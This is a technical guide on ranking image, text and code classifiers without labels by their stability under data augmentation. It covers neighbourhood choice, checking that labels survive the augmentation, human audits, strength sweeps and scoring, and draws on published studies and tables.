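RandAugment's average lead over ATC on the ImageNet shifts is less secure than it looks. ATC had the higher R² on the two test sets that use all 1,000 ImageNet classes (at least 0.98 against 0.81 on one, and 0.71 against 0.64 on the other). RandAugment led on the other four, which contain only some of the classes. Ng and colleagues kept the ATC threshold fitted on all 1,000 classes because they assumed that a tester wouldn't know which classes to expect. A tester who does know could fit a new threshold, and ATC might then do better. ImageNet-A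 also has fewer classes, so the threshold may explain part of ATC's collapse there. No method predicted accuracy on ImageNet-A well enough to be useful, as mean errors were about 30 points.

The results for small photographs also depend on the type of network. Erasing had an R² of about 0.8 for ResNets but only 0.1 for the older VGG networks, where tau was negative. Since the transformation and test sets were the same for both, copies with nothing left to classify can't fully explain erasing's poor average. RandAugment was much steadier, with an R² between 0.82 and 0.97 for every network type and test set, which is a good reason to prefer it when comparing models of different designs.

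In the study, training on a transformation only slightly weakened it as a test, even though every model might be expected to learn to ignore it. Among small-image models, tau for the flip-and-crop neighbourhood was 0.608 for those trained with flips and crops and 0.620 for those trained without them. For RandAugment on the ImageNet shifts, tau was 0.763 among 81 models with standard training and 0.650 among 74 trained with augmentation or other robustness methods.

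### Reviews and sentence pairs

| Method | Reviews, CNN | Reviews, RoBERTa | Pairs, CNN | Pairs, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSMBA | 0.662 (0.677) | 0.972 (0.832) | 0.575 (0.570) | 0.933 (0.750) |
| EDA | 0.641 (0.664) | 0.968 (0.830) | 0.577 (0.581) | 0.941 (0.789) |
| Back-translation | 0.550 (0.592) | 0.961 (0.813) | 0.509 (0.470) | 0.944 (0.759) |
| Random tokens | 0.409 (0.544) | 0.967 (0.821) | 0.451 (0.452) | 0.890 (0.688) |
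| ATC-NE | 0.760 (0.514) | 0.852 (0.707) | 0.576 (0.568) | 0.737 (0.557) |
| ATC-MC | 0.761 (0.517) | 0.869 (0.722) | 0.576 (0.568) | 0.769 (0.581) |

For RoBERTa models on reviews, all four neighbourhoods had an R² between 0.961 and 0.972. Replacing words at random, which takes almost no computation, did about as well as rebuilding the text with a language model, so a tester working with similar models and data can choose the most convenient method.

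The differences are larger for the CNNs. SSMBA has the highest R² of the four neighbourhoods, slightly ahead of EDA. ATC's R² is higher still, but SSMBA ordered the models better than ATC and had a smaller mean error, 1.9 points compared with 2.5. R² gives most weight to models far from the average, so a score can have a high R² if it separates a few very weak models from the rest, even if it puts the rest in the wrong order. Tau counts every pair of models equally, so it is more useful for choosing between similar models. Ng and colleagues don't say whether a few weak models explain ATC's higher R².

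SSMBA's lead among the neighbourhoods also depends on what the CNNs were trained on. For models trained on film reviews or e-book reviews, back-translation had an average R² of about 0.69 and SSMBA about 0.64. For models trained on clothing reviews, back-translation fell to 0.22 and SSMBA to 0.55.

On sentence pairs, EDA has the highest tau for both kinds of model, but back-translation has the highest R² for RoBERTa, where the three best methods are within about 0.01 of each other. Random replacement comes last in both columns.

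The detailed results in the study's appendix differ for RoBERTa. Averaged over all pairings of training and test genre, R² there is about 0.93 for SSMBA, 0.89 for back-translation, 0.71 for EDA and 0.39 for random replacement. However, the appendix prints the same back-translation and random replacement figures for CNNs as for RoBERTa, so at least one set must be wrong, and the appendix can't resolve the discrepancy. On this evidence, back-translation is the safest choice for pretrained models, because its R² is within 0.04 of the best method's whichever set of figures is right.

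These results all compare models of the same type. When Ng and colleagues ranked CNNs and RoBERTa models together, ATC, which uses the models' confidence, did better than any neighbourhood. Its tau was 0.66 on reviews, against 0.59 for SSMBA, and 0.64 on sentence pairs, against 0.57 for EDA and 0.30 for SSMBA. On small photographs, however, RandAugment ranked models of different designs better than ATC did (0.84 to 0.69). So for text, someone choosing between a small network and a large pretrained one may learn more from the models' confidence than from a neighbourhood.

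### Medical text

Ng and colleagues also tested the text models on two specialised datasets that none of them were trained on. One contains reviews of medicines from Drugs.com, and the other, MedNLI, contains sentence pairs based on clinical notes. The table gives R² for the RoBERTa models, with tau in brackets. Here tau compares models from all training domains together.

| Method | Drug reviews | Clinical pairs |
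|---|---|---|
| SSMBA | 0.941 (0.816) | 0.691 (0.463) |
| EDA | 0.884 (0.715) | 0.739 (0.540) |
| Back-translation | 0.906 (0.766) | 0.730 (0.527) |
| Random tokens | 0.918 (0.776) | 0.030 (0.012) |
| ATC-MC | 0.437 (0.436) | 0.734 (0.354) |

Random replacement was nearly as good as SSMBA on drug reviews but useless on clinical pairs. The study's text describes it as failing on both, but the figures for RoBERTa show failure only on the clinical pairs. Both datasets are full of medical terms, so unfamiliar vocabulary is unlikely to be the only cause of the gap, and the datasets differ more obviously in their task.

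The test worked much less well for the CNNs. No neighbourhood had an R² above 0.22 for them on clinical pairs, and ATC tended to rank the more accurate models lower.

### Why one word matters more in a pair

"A man plays a guitar" entails "A man plays an instrument". Changing one word is often enough to break this.

- "A woman plays a guitar" doesn't entail that a man plays anything.
- "A man carries a guitar" doesn't entail that he plays it.
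- "A man plays a guitar" doesn't entail "A man plays an accordion".

When a task depends on the relation between two sentences, replacing a word, such as "guitar" with "violin", is harmless only if it preserves that relation. In a review, more words can be changed without affecting the rating. For example, a five-star review might say "The battery lasts all day and the screen is sharp. Setup was easy, and I would buy it again." Changing "day" to "week", "screen" to "camera" and "easy" to "quick" still leaves a five-star review. Changing "sharp" to "dim" might lower the rating by a star, but the rest would still be praise.

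Six of the ten words in the guitar pair carry the relation: "man", "plays" and "guitar" in one sentence, and "man", "plays" and "instrument" in the other. If each word has a 15% chance of being replaced at random, at least one of these six changes in 62% of the copies. A good classifier should often change its answer on those copies, but the test will penalise it for these changes, as with the mirrored letters.

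Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, measured this difference between tasks. Their measure, block sensitivity, is roughly the number of separate parts of a text that can each change the correct answer. The sensitivity of one part P is the variance of the answer when only that part changes:

s(f, x, P) = Var[f(X)], over texts X that match x everywhere outside P

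The block sensitivity of the whole text is the largest total that any division into separate parts can give:

bs(f, x) = max Σᵢ s(f, x, Pᵢ), over all divisions of x into parts P₁, P₂, …

The answer f ranges from −1 to 1. Each part contributes the variance of f across its replacements, which is 1 when half of them give −1 and half give 1, and 0 when none of them changes the answer. Hahn and colleagues generated ten replacements for each part with a language model, so the variance reflects what people might plausibly write there. They got the answers from RoBERTa.

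In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the language model replaced one adjective only with words that kept the review positive, because the surrounding adjectives are also positive, so that part had a sensitivity of 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", it replaced "funny" with words ranging from "honest" to "bleak", and the sensitivity was 0.58. The first sentence repeats its sentiment, as long reviews do, which makes its label less likely to change. Its block sensitivity was 0.93, compared with 1.88 for the second sentence.

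Their entailment example pairs a premise about Steve Jobs, who resigned from Apple after its executives attacked him, with the hypothesis "Steve Jobs worked for Apple". Five parts of the pair are highly sensitive, two in the premise and three in the hypothesis. Changing "Apple" to "Google" in the hypothesis is enough to break the entailment.

Of the 15 tasks, those that classify short texts by sentiment or similar properties had low sensitivity, mostly below three. The highest averages were for RTE (judging entailment between two texts), MRPC (deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases) and WSC (finding what a pronoun refers to). But two other tasks with sentence pairs, spotting duplicate questions and rating similarity, had low scores close to those for sentiment. A tester should therefore consider what the task requires, not just how many sentences it involves.

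Sensitivity also rose with input length in the harder group of tasks, but in the simple classification tasks it stopped rising after the first few words. A fixed replacement rate is therefore riskier for a long entailment pair, which has more words to replace and more places where a replacement changes the answer.

RoBERTa's own mistakes could have inflated these scores, so Hahn and colleagues asked people to label altered versions of 60 sentiment texts and 30 entailment pairs. The human labels gave lower sensitivity for entailment, but the gap between the two tasks remained. This is good support for the explanation, though it comes from different datasets than the neighbourhood study used. It also doesn't explain why random replacement did so well on ordinary pairs with RoBERTa, if 0.890 is the right figure. If the appendix's 0.39 is right, random replacement did poorly on ordinary pairs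 as well as on clinical notes.

### Measuring suitability in advance

Choosing a transformation by testing thousands of models takes a lot of compute. Zhu, An and Huang (2021) proposed a measure that needs only the data and the transformation, called the sample covering number, in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*. It is the size of the smallest set of examples from which the transformation can approximately recreate the whole dataset.

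In a set of six photographs showing three chairs from two sides each, a change of viewpoint can turn one photograph of a chair into the other. One photograph of each chair is therefore enough to cover the set, and the covering number is 3. A small rotation can't turn any of the photographs into another, so all six are needed and the covering number is 6. Zhu and colleagues argue that a model benefits more from invariance to a transformation when the covering number is smaller, because the model has fewer truly different examples to learn.

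They estimate the number in three steps.

1. For each pair of images, transform both in many ways and find the smallest distance between any two results.
2. Allow indirect routes, so that two images also count as close if a chain of other images connects them cheaply.
3. Search for a small set of images that has every other image within a chosen distance. Finding the smallest set is too slow in general, so the method gives an upper limit.

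Cropping had the smallest covering number on CIFAR-10, and changing the viewpoint had the smallest on ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional objects. When classifiers were trained on the full datasets with each transformation, these two also gave the highest test accuracy on the same datasets.

| Training copies | CIFAR-10 | ShapeNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 91.8 |
| Flips | 89.7 | 92.1 |
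| Rotations | 89.9 | 91.9 |
| Crops | 92.5 | 92.6 |
| New viewpoints | Not tested | 94.4 |

Cropping was the best of these transformations for training on CIFAR-10, yet flip and crop was the worst neighbourhood for ranking models on similar photographs. The two studies may have used crops of different severity, and Ng and colleagues allowed crops as small as 8% of the image. The covering number also ignores labels. A transformation that could turn every image plain grey would have a covering number of 1, the best possible, although no classifier could use the copies. Zhu and colleagues say that the transformation must preserve the correct label and that the tester may need domain knowledge to ensure this. Testers can use the covering number to choose among label-preserving transformations, but not to identify them.

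Another of their experiments shows that invariance is only a partial guide to accuracy, even when the transformation is well chosen. They penalised a ShapeNet classifier for changing its output when the viewpoint changed. With no penalty, its prediction stayed the same under the worst viewpoint 62% of the time, and its test accuracy was 91.8%. A moderate penalty raised these figures to 87% and 94.7%. The strongest penalty raised stability to 90%, but accuracy fell back to 91.9%, about the same as with no penalty.

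### How much the results depend on the models

The study's ranking of methods is least reliable where the gaps are small. SSMBA's lead over EDA on reviews is 0.02 in R² for CNNs and 0.004 for RoBERTa. The models also aren't independent. All 332 RoBERTa models for reviews started from the same pretrained network, so they provide much less evidence than 332 unrelated designs would.

Label noise complicates the comparison between RoBERTa and CNNs. Ng and colleagues suggest that the neighbourhoods worked so well for RoBERTa because pretraining had made it insensitive to changes that preserve meaning. But for reviews, they trained some of the RoBERTa models, and none of the CNNs, with 20% or 40% of the labels replaced at random. Models that have memorised wrong labels are likely to be less accurate and less stable, which would raise the R² of any stability score. Label noise probably isn't the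 full explanation, because the CNNs for sentence pairs had the same noise and their R² stayed below 0.6. Still, an engineer choosing between properly trained models shouldn't expect an R² of 0.97.

The ImageNet models are closer to a realistic choice because other researchers built them for use, but they are old, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to early versions of CLIP (2021). ATC is no longer the newest alternative either. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) cites later methods for estimating accuracy without labels, including MaNo (2024). Researchers are still asking whether stability adds anything to confidence, as in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026).

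Robustness tests also have uses other than predicting accuracy. A classifier for a drone-mounted camera has to cope with rotated images, so the tester should rotate them even if another transformation ranks models better. Erasing is a poor way to rank digit classifiers, but a bank whose scanner leaves blots on cheques still needs to know how blots affect its classifier.

### Newer models and computer code

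There seems to be no direct replication on recent large language models. In the closest comparison, Lunardi and colleagues found that consistency under paraphrase was associated with accuracy only among the larger models. Including models that barely beat guessing may therefore produce a misleading ranking.

*Say It Another Way* (2025) gives another reason to leave out very weak models. It reports the accuracy of nine models on original questions and on controlled and uncontrolled paraphrases. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 fell from 56.7% on the original questions to 55.5% on controlled paraphrases and 54.3% on uncontrolled ones. MPT-7B, an older model, stayed between 26% and 27% throughout, but its accuracy could hardly fall because it was already close to the 25% expected from guessing.

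Code has an advantage over ordinary language because a tester can often guarantee that an altered program behaves like the original. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) makes five behaviour-preserving changes to Python programs: renaming variables, mirroring comparisons (turning "a < b" into "b > a"), swapping the branches of an if-statement, turning for-loops into while-loops and partly unrolling loops.

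The guarantee covers only what the program does when it runs. Renaming "total_price" to "x7" doesn't affect the output, but it removes information that a model needs if its task is to explain the code to a person. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of the field, also points out that tasks such as translation and optimisation may call for changes that don't preserve meaning and so produce different outputs.

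Studies of code disagree about which changes upset models most.

- *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) tested whether models could tell that two programs are equivalent. Rewriting the logic, for instance by flipping an if-condition, hurt them slightly more than renaming variables or reordering statements.
- In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025), five of six models coped better with changes to whole statements, such as inserting code that does nothing, than with changes to single words. The tests used HumanEval, a set of programming problems.
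- *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) found that coding agents, which work on software with some independence, are sensitive to how the surrounding code is structured.

These findings come from different tasks and edits, so they don't necessarily conflict, but they make it risky to rely on one kind of edit. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025), a study of translation from C to Rust, spreads its edits over six levels, from comments and indentation to decision logic, so that no single kind dominates the result. This resembles RandAugment's mixture of image operations and seems the best default for code. These studies measure how the edits affect performance, but not whether stability under them predicts accuracy on unfamiliar software.

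### Choices by task

The first choices below are for comparing models on one task without labels. The ratings reflect the size of the gaps, the variety of the models and the conflicts between the published figures.

| Task | First choice | Avoid | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large photographs | RandAugment | Erasing alone | Moderate: varied models, but ATC is close |
| Small photographs | RandAugment | Flip and crop, or erasing alone | Fairly strong: a clear lead on average over four network types |
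| Digits | RandAugment or small shifts | Flip and crop, erasing | Strong on what to avoid; only 54 models of one type |
| Reviews, pretrained models | Any of the four text methods | No clear loser | Strong that the choice matters little; weak on the order |
| Reviews, CNNs | SSMBA or EDA | Random tokens | Moderate: ATC has a higher R² but a lower tau |
| Sentence pairs, pretrained models | Back-translation | Random tokens | Weak: small gaps and conflicting figures |
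| Clinical sentence pairs, pretrained models | EDA or back-translation | Random tokens | Moderate: a very large gap, but one dataset |
| Questions for large language models | Paraphrases checked for meaning | Unchecked paraphrases, models close to guessing | Indirect: few tests of whether stability predicts accuracy |
| Code | A mixture of edits that preserve behaviour | One kind of edit alone | Indirect: studies measure lost performance |

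## Checking that the correct answer survives and setting the strength

The test counts every change in the model's answer as instability, which is fair only if the correct answer has stayed the same. A transformation that preserves the correct answer in one set of reviews may not do so in another, so testers have to check the copies made from their own data. The correct answer can also change with the strength of the transformation. For example, a 6 rotated by 20 degrees is still a 6, but it becomes a 9 at 180 degrees.

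### Writing down what should change

Before drawing any copies, a tester can write down which changes must leave the answer the same and which should alter it. Otherwise, it is easy to see that a copy changed the model's answer and decide afterwards that the new answer was justified. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method with a type of test for each kind of change.

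- An **invariance test** makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline shouldn't change its sentiment.
- A **directional test** makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to the tweet shouldn't make it more positive, and a model fails if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1.

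Both are forms of metamorphic testing, so neither needs the correct label. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies them to in-context learning, where a language model learns a task from its prompt.

The same edit can belong to either type, depending on the task. The table gives the expected effect of four edits to the review "The battery lasts all day and the screen is sharp".

| Edit | Star rating | Parts the customer mentions |
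|---|---|---|
| "screen" becomes "display" | Same | Same |
| "day" becomes "week" | Same | Same |
| "screen" becomes "camera" | Same | Changes |
| "sharp" becomes "dim" | Falls | Same |

If a text method often makes edits of the last kind, a tester comparing sentiment classifiers needs to filter the copies or lower the method's strength.

### How label changes distort the score

Suppose 20% of the augmented copies of every input in a two-class task belong to the other class. A perfect classifier labels these copies correctly and, with many copies per input, scores 0.8. A classifier that gives every input the same label is useless but scores 1, so a tester who picks the higher score would choose it over the perfect classifier.

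Label changes do less harm when models differ only in how many random errors they make. Let s be the share of copies whose correct class has changed, and a the share of copies that a model classifies correctly. If its errors are random, the share of copies it puts in the original's class is

(1 − s)a + s(1 − a) = s + (1 − 2s)a

Two models that are right on 100% and 90% of copies score 1 and 0.9 when no labels change. When s is 0.2, they score 0.80 and 0.74, so the order is still correct but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. At s = 0.5, the gap disappears. The order reverses only when the less accurate model ignores the features that decide the class.

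The damage also depends on how the label changes are spread. Ng and colleagues scored ten copies together with the original. If five of the ten change class, a perfect classifier scores 6/11, or about 0.55. If all ten change class, it scores 10/11, because the ten copies agree and only the original differs.

### Automatic filters

The quickest check on a text is to turn the original and the copy into vectors and reject the copy if their cosine similarity is too low, but the limit is hard to choose. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, studied this problem using TextFooler, an adversarial attack program that swaps words for near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. TextFooler accepted any new word with a similarity of at least 0.5 to the old one. Morris and colleagues used people's ratings to set much higher limits of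 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole passages. With these limits and a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate against a BERT classifier of film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

Similarity between whole passages is a weak check by itself, because a passage with one changed word still shares all its other words with the original. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, compared four attack programs. BAE had the strictest limit on sentence similarity, at 0.936, but people gave its word swaps the lowest ratings for preserving meaning, an average of 1.85 out of 7 when they saw the surrounding words.

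Limits on word similarity seem to matter more than limits on sentence similarity or a grammar checker. When Morris and colleagues removed the word-similarity limit from their stricter version of TextFooler, its success rate on business reviews rose from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing the sentence-similarity limit raised it to only 22.9%, and removing the grammar checker to 5.8%. These are rates of successful attacks, not of damaged texts, but they suggest that a tester who replaces words should compare the words as well as the sentences. Word comparison isn't possible with back-translation, because it leaves no matching pairs of words.

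Strict limits also reject some acceptable swaps. Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to approve a swap when its similarity was higher, but they still approved some that a word limit of 0.9 and a sentence limit of 0.98 would reject. Limits don't carry over between encoders (the networks that produce the vectors), because two encoders can give the same pair of sentences different similarities.

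Faghih and colleagues applied a stricter filter to their rewordings, using an inference model to check whether the original and the reworded copy each follow from the other. Checking both directions catches lost qualifiers, such as a dropped "usually". The filter needs two model runs per copy, and it has three weaknesses.

- It checks the meaning, but the correct answer may depend on something else. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the correct class.
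- It rejects harmless copies. Changing "screen" to "camera" alters the meaning of a review but not its star rating.
- The inference model makes mistakes. People still rejected some of the question pairs that had passed all the filters of Faghih and colleagues.

No filter can be perfect unless it can already do the task. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this for distance measures in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Suppose a measure always put inputs with the same correct answer closer together than inputs with different answers. You could then classify any new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example. Building such a measure is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

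### The entropy check

Ng and colleagues propose a check that needs no human readers and also works for images. It uses the entropy of a classifier's predictions, −Σ p log p, which is higher when the classifier is less certain. The tester subtracts the entropy on the original image from the entropy on the altered one and averages the difference over many images. If a transformation often leaves nothing to classify, the average should rise sharply.

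They tried this on the digit classifiers from their main comparison. For each of 12 transformation settings, they compared the rise in entropy with how well neighbourhood invariance ranked the models. It ranked them similarly well under most settings that raised entropy by less than about 0.1. It failed under the two settings above that level, random erasing and flip-and-crop, which made the classifiers much less certain.

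A rise of 0.1 in entropy is small. Suppose a classifier gives "3" a probability of 95% and divides the rest equally among the other nine digits. Its entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.31. If the probability of "3" falls to 93% on the augmented copy, the entropy rises to 0.41. A few ruined copies can also raise the average entropy by 0.1 or more. If nine copies in ten leave the entropy at 0.31 and the tenth makes all ten digits equally likely, the average rises by 0.2.

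The check relies on the tested model's uncertainty, so it can miss copies whose correct answer has changed. A mirrored "b" is a clear "d", and a good letter classifier will be as confident about the copy as about the original. A sentiment classifier may likewise be as confident that "the screen is dim" is negative as it was that "the screen is sharp" is positive. The check can also reject a good transformation. A classifier that wasn't trained on tilted digits may be uncertain about a legible one, which is a weakness the test should reveal. Including a model known to handle tilted digits in the check would help with the second problem but not the first.

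The threshold of 0.1 comes from two failed transformations, one type of network and one kind of image. A suitable threshold also depends on the number of classes, since the highest possible entropy is 2.30 with ten classes and 0.69 with two. For a different task, it is safer to compare several transformations and look at some copies from any that raise the entropy unusually high. The check also requires access to the model's probabilities.

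### What readers found in altered texts

Human readers are slower and more expensive than a filter or a classifier, but they can recognise label changes that those miss. Much of the published evidence comes from studies of attack programs, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers asked.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper that introduced TextFooler, had two people judge whether each altered sentence was similar to its source. Morris and colleagues object to this question because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people rated each text, with 100 texts for each combination of program and dataset. TextFooler, which changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike" in one film review,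 averaged 3.28. GeneticAttack, an older program, averaged 2.70. Both scores are below 4, the rating for "agree".

Hauser and colleagues asked about individual word swaps, then estimated how many altered texts contained only acceptable ones. If v is the share of acceptable swaps and p(i) is the share of texts with i swaps, the estimate is

share of valid texts = Σᵢ p(i) × vⁱ

For TextFooler, 24% of swaps scored above 5 out of 7 when people saw the surrounding words. A text with one swap therefore has a 24% chance of being valid, and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Over all texts, Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's attacks and about 1% of BAE's are valid, so they claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks don't preserve meaning. The formula assumes that swaps are independent. They acknowledge that this is untrue, but think it makes their estimate of valid attacks too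 high.

A neighbourhood test only needs the correct label to stay the same, which is a much easier condition to meet. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label film and business reviews, some of them altered by nine programs, as positive or negative. Their answers matched the dataset's label for 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the originals. Hauser and colleagues also studied four of these programs.

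| Program | Source of new words | Swaps rated above 5 out of 7 (Hauser and colleagues) | Texts that kept their label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Word vectors adjusted with lists of synonyms and antonyms | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 3% | 55.4% |

The two studies rank the programs in the same order, but their percentages differ widely. Hardly any of TextFooler's texts passed the strict test of meaning, yet people labelled them almost as accurately as the originals. The masked language models did worst in both studies, so SSMBA and other methods that fill gaps with plausible words may also change the correct answer.

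Dyrmishi and colleagues report that 28% of the altered texts changed class, but this figure includes ordinary disagreement, since people also gave 11% of the original texts a different label from the dataset's. If people misread altered texts as often as originals, about 22% of the altered texts truly changed class. The same calculation gives about 4% for TextFooler and 43% for BAE.

The effect also depends on the task. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that when people judged whether question pairs altered by TextFooler were duplicates, they were right on only 71.5% of them. The paper attributes this mostly to poor synonyms, such as changing "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer".

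All these figures probably overstate the problem for a neighbourhood test, because an attack program keeps only the copies that changed a classifier's answer, and a good classifier should change its answer when the correct label changes. Suppose 5% of all copies have a new correct label, and a classifier changes its answer on 90% of those copies and on 5% of the others. Nearly half of the copies that changed its answer would then have a new correct label, compared with 5% of all copies.

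### Reading a sample

For the same reason, a tester should estimate the rate of label changes from randomly drawn copies, not from the model's apparent failures. Dyrmishi and colleagues provide a good design. They mixed altered and unaltered texts, made sure that nobody labelled both versions of the same text, and asked for the label before asking about meaning. Readers' labels for the unaltered texts show how often they disagree with the dataset even when nothing has changed.

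Checking about 100 copies is enough to find a serious problem. If 10 of them have changed class, the true rate is probably between 6% and 17%. With 40 changes in 400 copies, the range narrows to 7–13%. Even if the true rate is 3%, a sample of 100 copies will contain no changes about one time in twenty. These calculations assume one copy per original. Reading all ten copies of a few inputs also shows whether label changes are concentrated in certain inputs.

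One reader per copy is rarely enough. Morris and colleagues had ten people rate each pair of texts on a five-point scale, and only about five chose the most common answer. People usually agree more easily on labels than on how similar two texts are in meaning, and a majority vote removes many individual mistakes. If each of three readers is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. At the six cents per label that Morris and colleagues paid, three readings of 100 copies would cost $18. Medical images or legal texts would need specialists and cost much more.

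### Finding the right strength

A weak transformation hardly changes any model's answers, so every model scores close to 1 and their ranking can be due to chance. A strong transformation leaves copies with no correct answer or a different one, so the scores no longer reflect how well the models do the task. The useful settings are in between, and a tester can find them with a sweep, which repeats the test at several strengths.

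Ng and colleagues tested SSMBA on toy reviews, varying the share of corrupted tokens from 5% to 85%. The models were convolutional networks trained on other product categories. As corruption increased, Kendall's tau between invariance and accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, but it was still 0.416 at 85%. Ignoring ties, that means the invariance scores ordered about 71% of model pairs correctly.

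This tolerance is surprising, but it doesn't show that the copies still deserved their original star ratings. In a 67-token review, 85% corruption selects about 57 tokens, and SSMBA leaves about six of those unchanged, along with the ten it didn't select. A few of the unchanged tokens may be enough to show whether the customer was pleased. Another possible reason for the tolerance is that models that answer erratically on damaged text also tend to be less accurate on normal text. The sweep covered one method, one product category and one type of network, so other tasks, especially those with sentence pairs, may tolerate less corruption.

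The invented figures below show what a sweep might look like for two sentiment classifiers.

| Tokens corrupted | Copies that keep their label, according to readers | Score of model A | Score of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 15% | 98% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.68 | 0.66 |

At 5% corruption, the models score almost the same. The gap is largest at 30%, but 7% of the copies have changed class at that level, so the models may be losing points for correct answers. A cautious tester would choose 15%, where the gap is clear and few copies have changed class.

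With a small labelled set, say 200 examples, and several models whose accuracy on it differs, a tester could proceed as follows.

1. List the changes that should and shouldn't affect the answer.
2. Choose four or five strengths and make one set of copies at each, to use with every model.
3. Have people label about 100 random copies per strength, mixed with originals. Drop any strength at which more than about 5% of the labels change, after allowing for readers' mistakes on the originals.
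4. On half of the labelled examples, compute each model's invariance at the remaining strengths, and compare the ranking with the models' accuracy.
5. Choose the strength with the highest tau. If several are close, take one in the middle of the range.
6. Check the choice on the other half, then keep it fixed for the unlabelled data.

The 5% limit is a judgement. In a two-class task, reaching it lowers a perfect classifier's score to about 0.95, which may be too large a drop if the models differ by only 0.02. The small labelled set also limits precision. An accuracy of 80% measured on 100 examples has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so models within a few points of each other are effectively tied. With only five models, reversing one pair changes tau by 0.2.

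The labelled examples should come from the new domain if possible, because a strength that is safe for product reviews may not be safe for clinical notes. Ng and colleagues also advise checking the results against a labelled test set, since an unsuitable transformation can make the estimates too high.

### Models that change too little

The readers' labels also limit how steady a model should be. If people say that 93% of copies keep their label and a model scores 0.99 for steadiness, the model is probably keeping its answer on some copies where the correct answer has changed. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance and distinguish it from the opposite failure near an input, where a model changes its answer even though the correct answer stays the same.

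They demonstrated the second kind on handwritten digits. For each test image, they searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within a fixed limit. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who labelled it agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the automatic method succeeded on 37% of images, and altering images by hand succeeded on 88%.

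One of the tested classifiers was mathematically guaranteed to give the correct original label for 87% of test images, however the pixels changed within that limit. It agreed with people on only 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of those altered by hand. A classifier that never changed its answer would also score 12% on the hand-altered images, because people saw a new digit in the other 88%. The model was very robust by the usual definition, but its guarantee covered images whose correct label had changed.

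Among the models Tramèr and colleagues tested, those more robust to pixel changes disagreed with people more often on images altered to change the correct label. They used only digits because no other image task had robust enough models, but they expect the same trade-off on other tasks. They also searched for these label-changing images deliberately, so such failures would be rarer among randomly altered copies. Even so, training a model to ignore a transformation can make it too insensitive if some of the altered examples need a new label.

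Directional tests can detect excessive invariance if they require the answer to change. A classifier that always gives the same answer passes the "You are lame" test, because its sentiment score never rises, but it fails any test in which the correct answer changes class.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran both types of test on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that detect duplicate questions. Replacing a person's name with the same new name in both questions should not change the answer, but BERT failed 11.8% of these tests and RoBERTa failed 9.4%. Replacing the name in only one question should mean the two are no longer duplicates, and here BERT failed 35.1% of the tests and RoBERTa failed 30.1%. An invariance test alone would not have revealed the larger problem, which is that the classifiers often treated questions about two different people as duplicates.

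## Choosing the score and the number of samples

After choosing a neighbourhood and a strength, a tester must decide how to score a model's answers and how many inputs and copies to use. Either decision can change which model ranks higher.

### Six scores on one set of outputs

Suppose two sentiment classifiers read a positive review and four altered copies of it, all still positive. The table gives the probability that each classifier assigns to "positive". A classifier answers "negative" when this probability is below 0.5.

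| | Original | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Model A is unsure and wrong every time, but it never changes its answer. Model B is confident and right until the last copy.

| Score | Calculation | Needs | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class share | Share of the five answers in the most common class | Predicted classes | 1 | 0.80 |
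| Agreement with the original | Share of the four copies that get the original's answer | Predicted classes | 1 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy on the copies | Share of the four copies classified correctly | Predicted classes and correct labels | 0 | 0.75 |
| Entropy of the class shares | −Σ s log s, where s is each class's share of the five answers | Predicted classes | 0 | 0.50 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Distance between the probabilities on the original and on a copy, averaged over copies | Probabilities | 0.001 | 0.083 |
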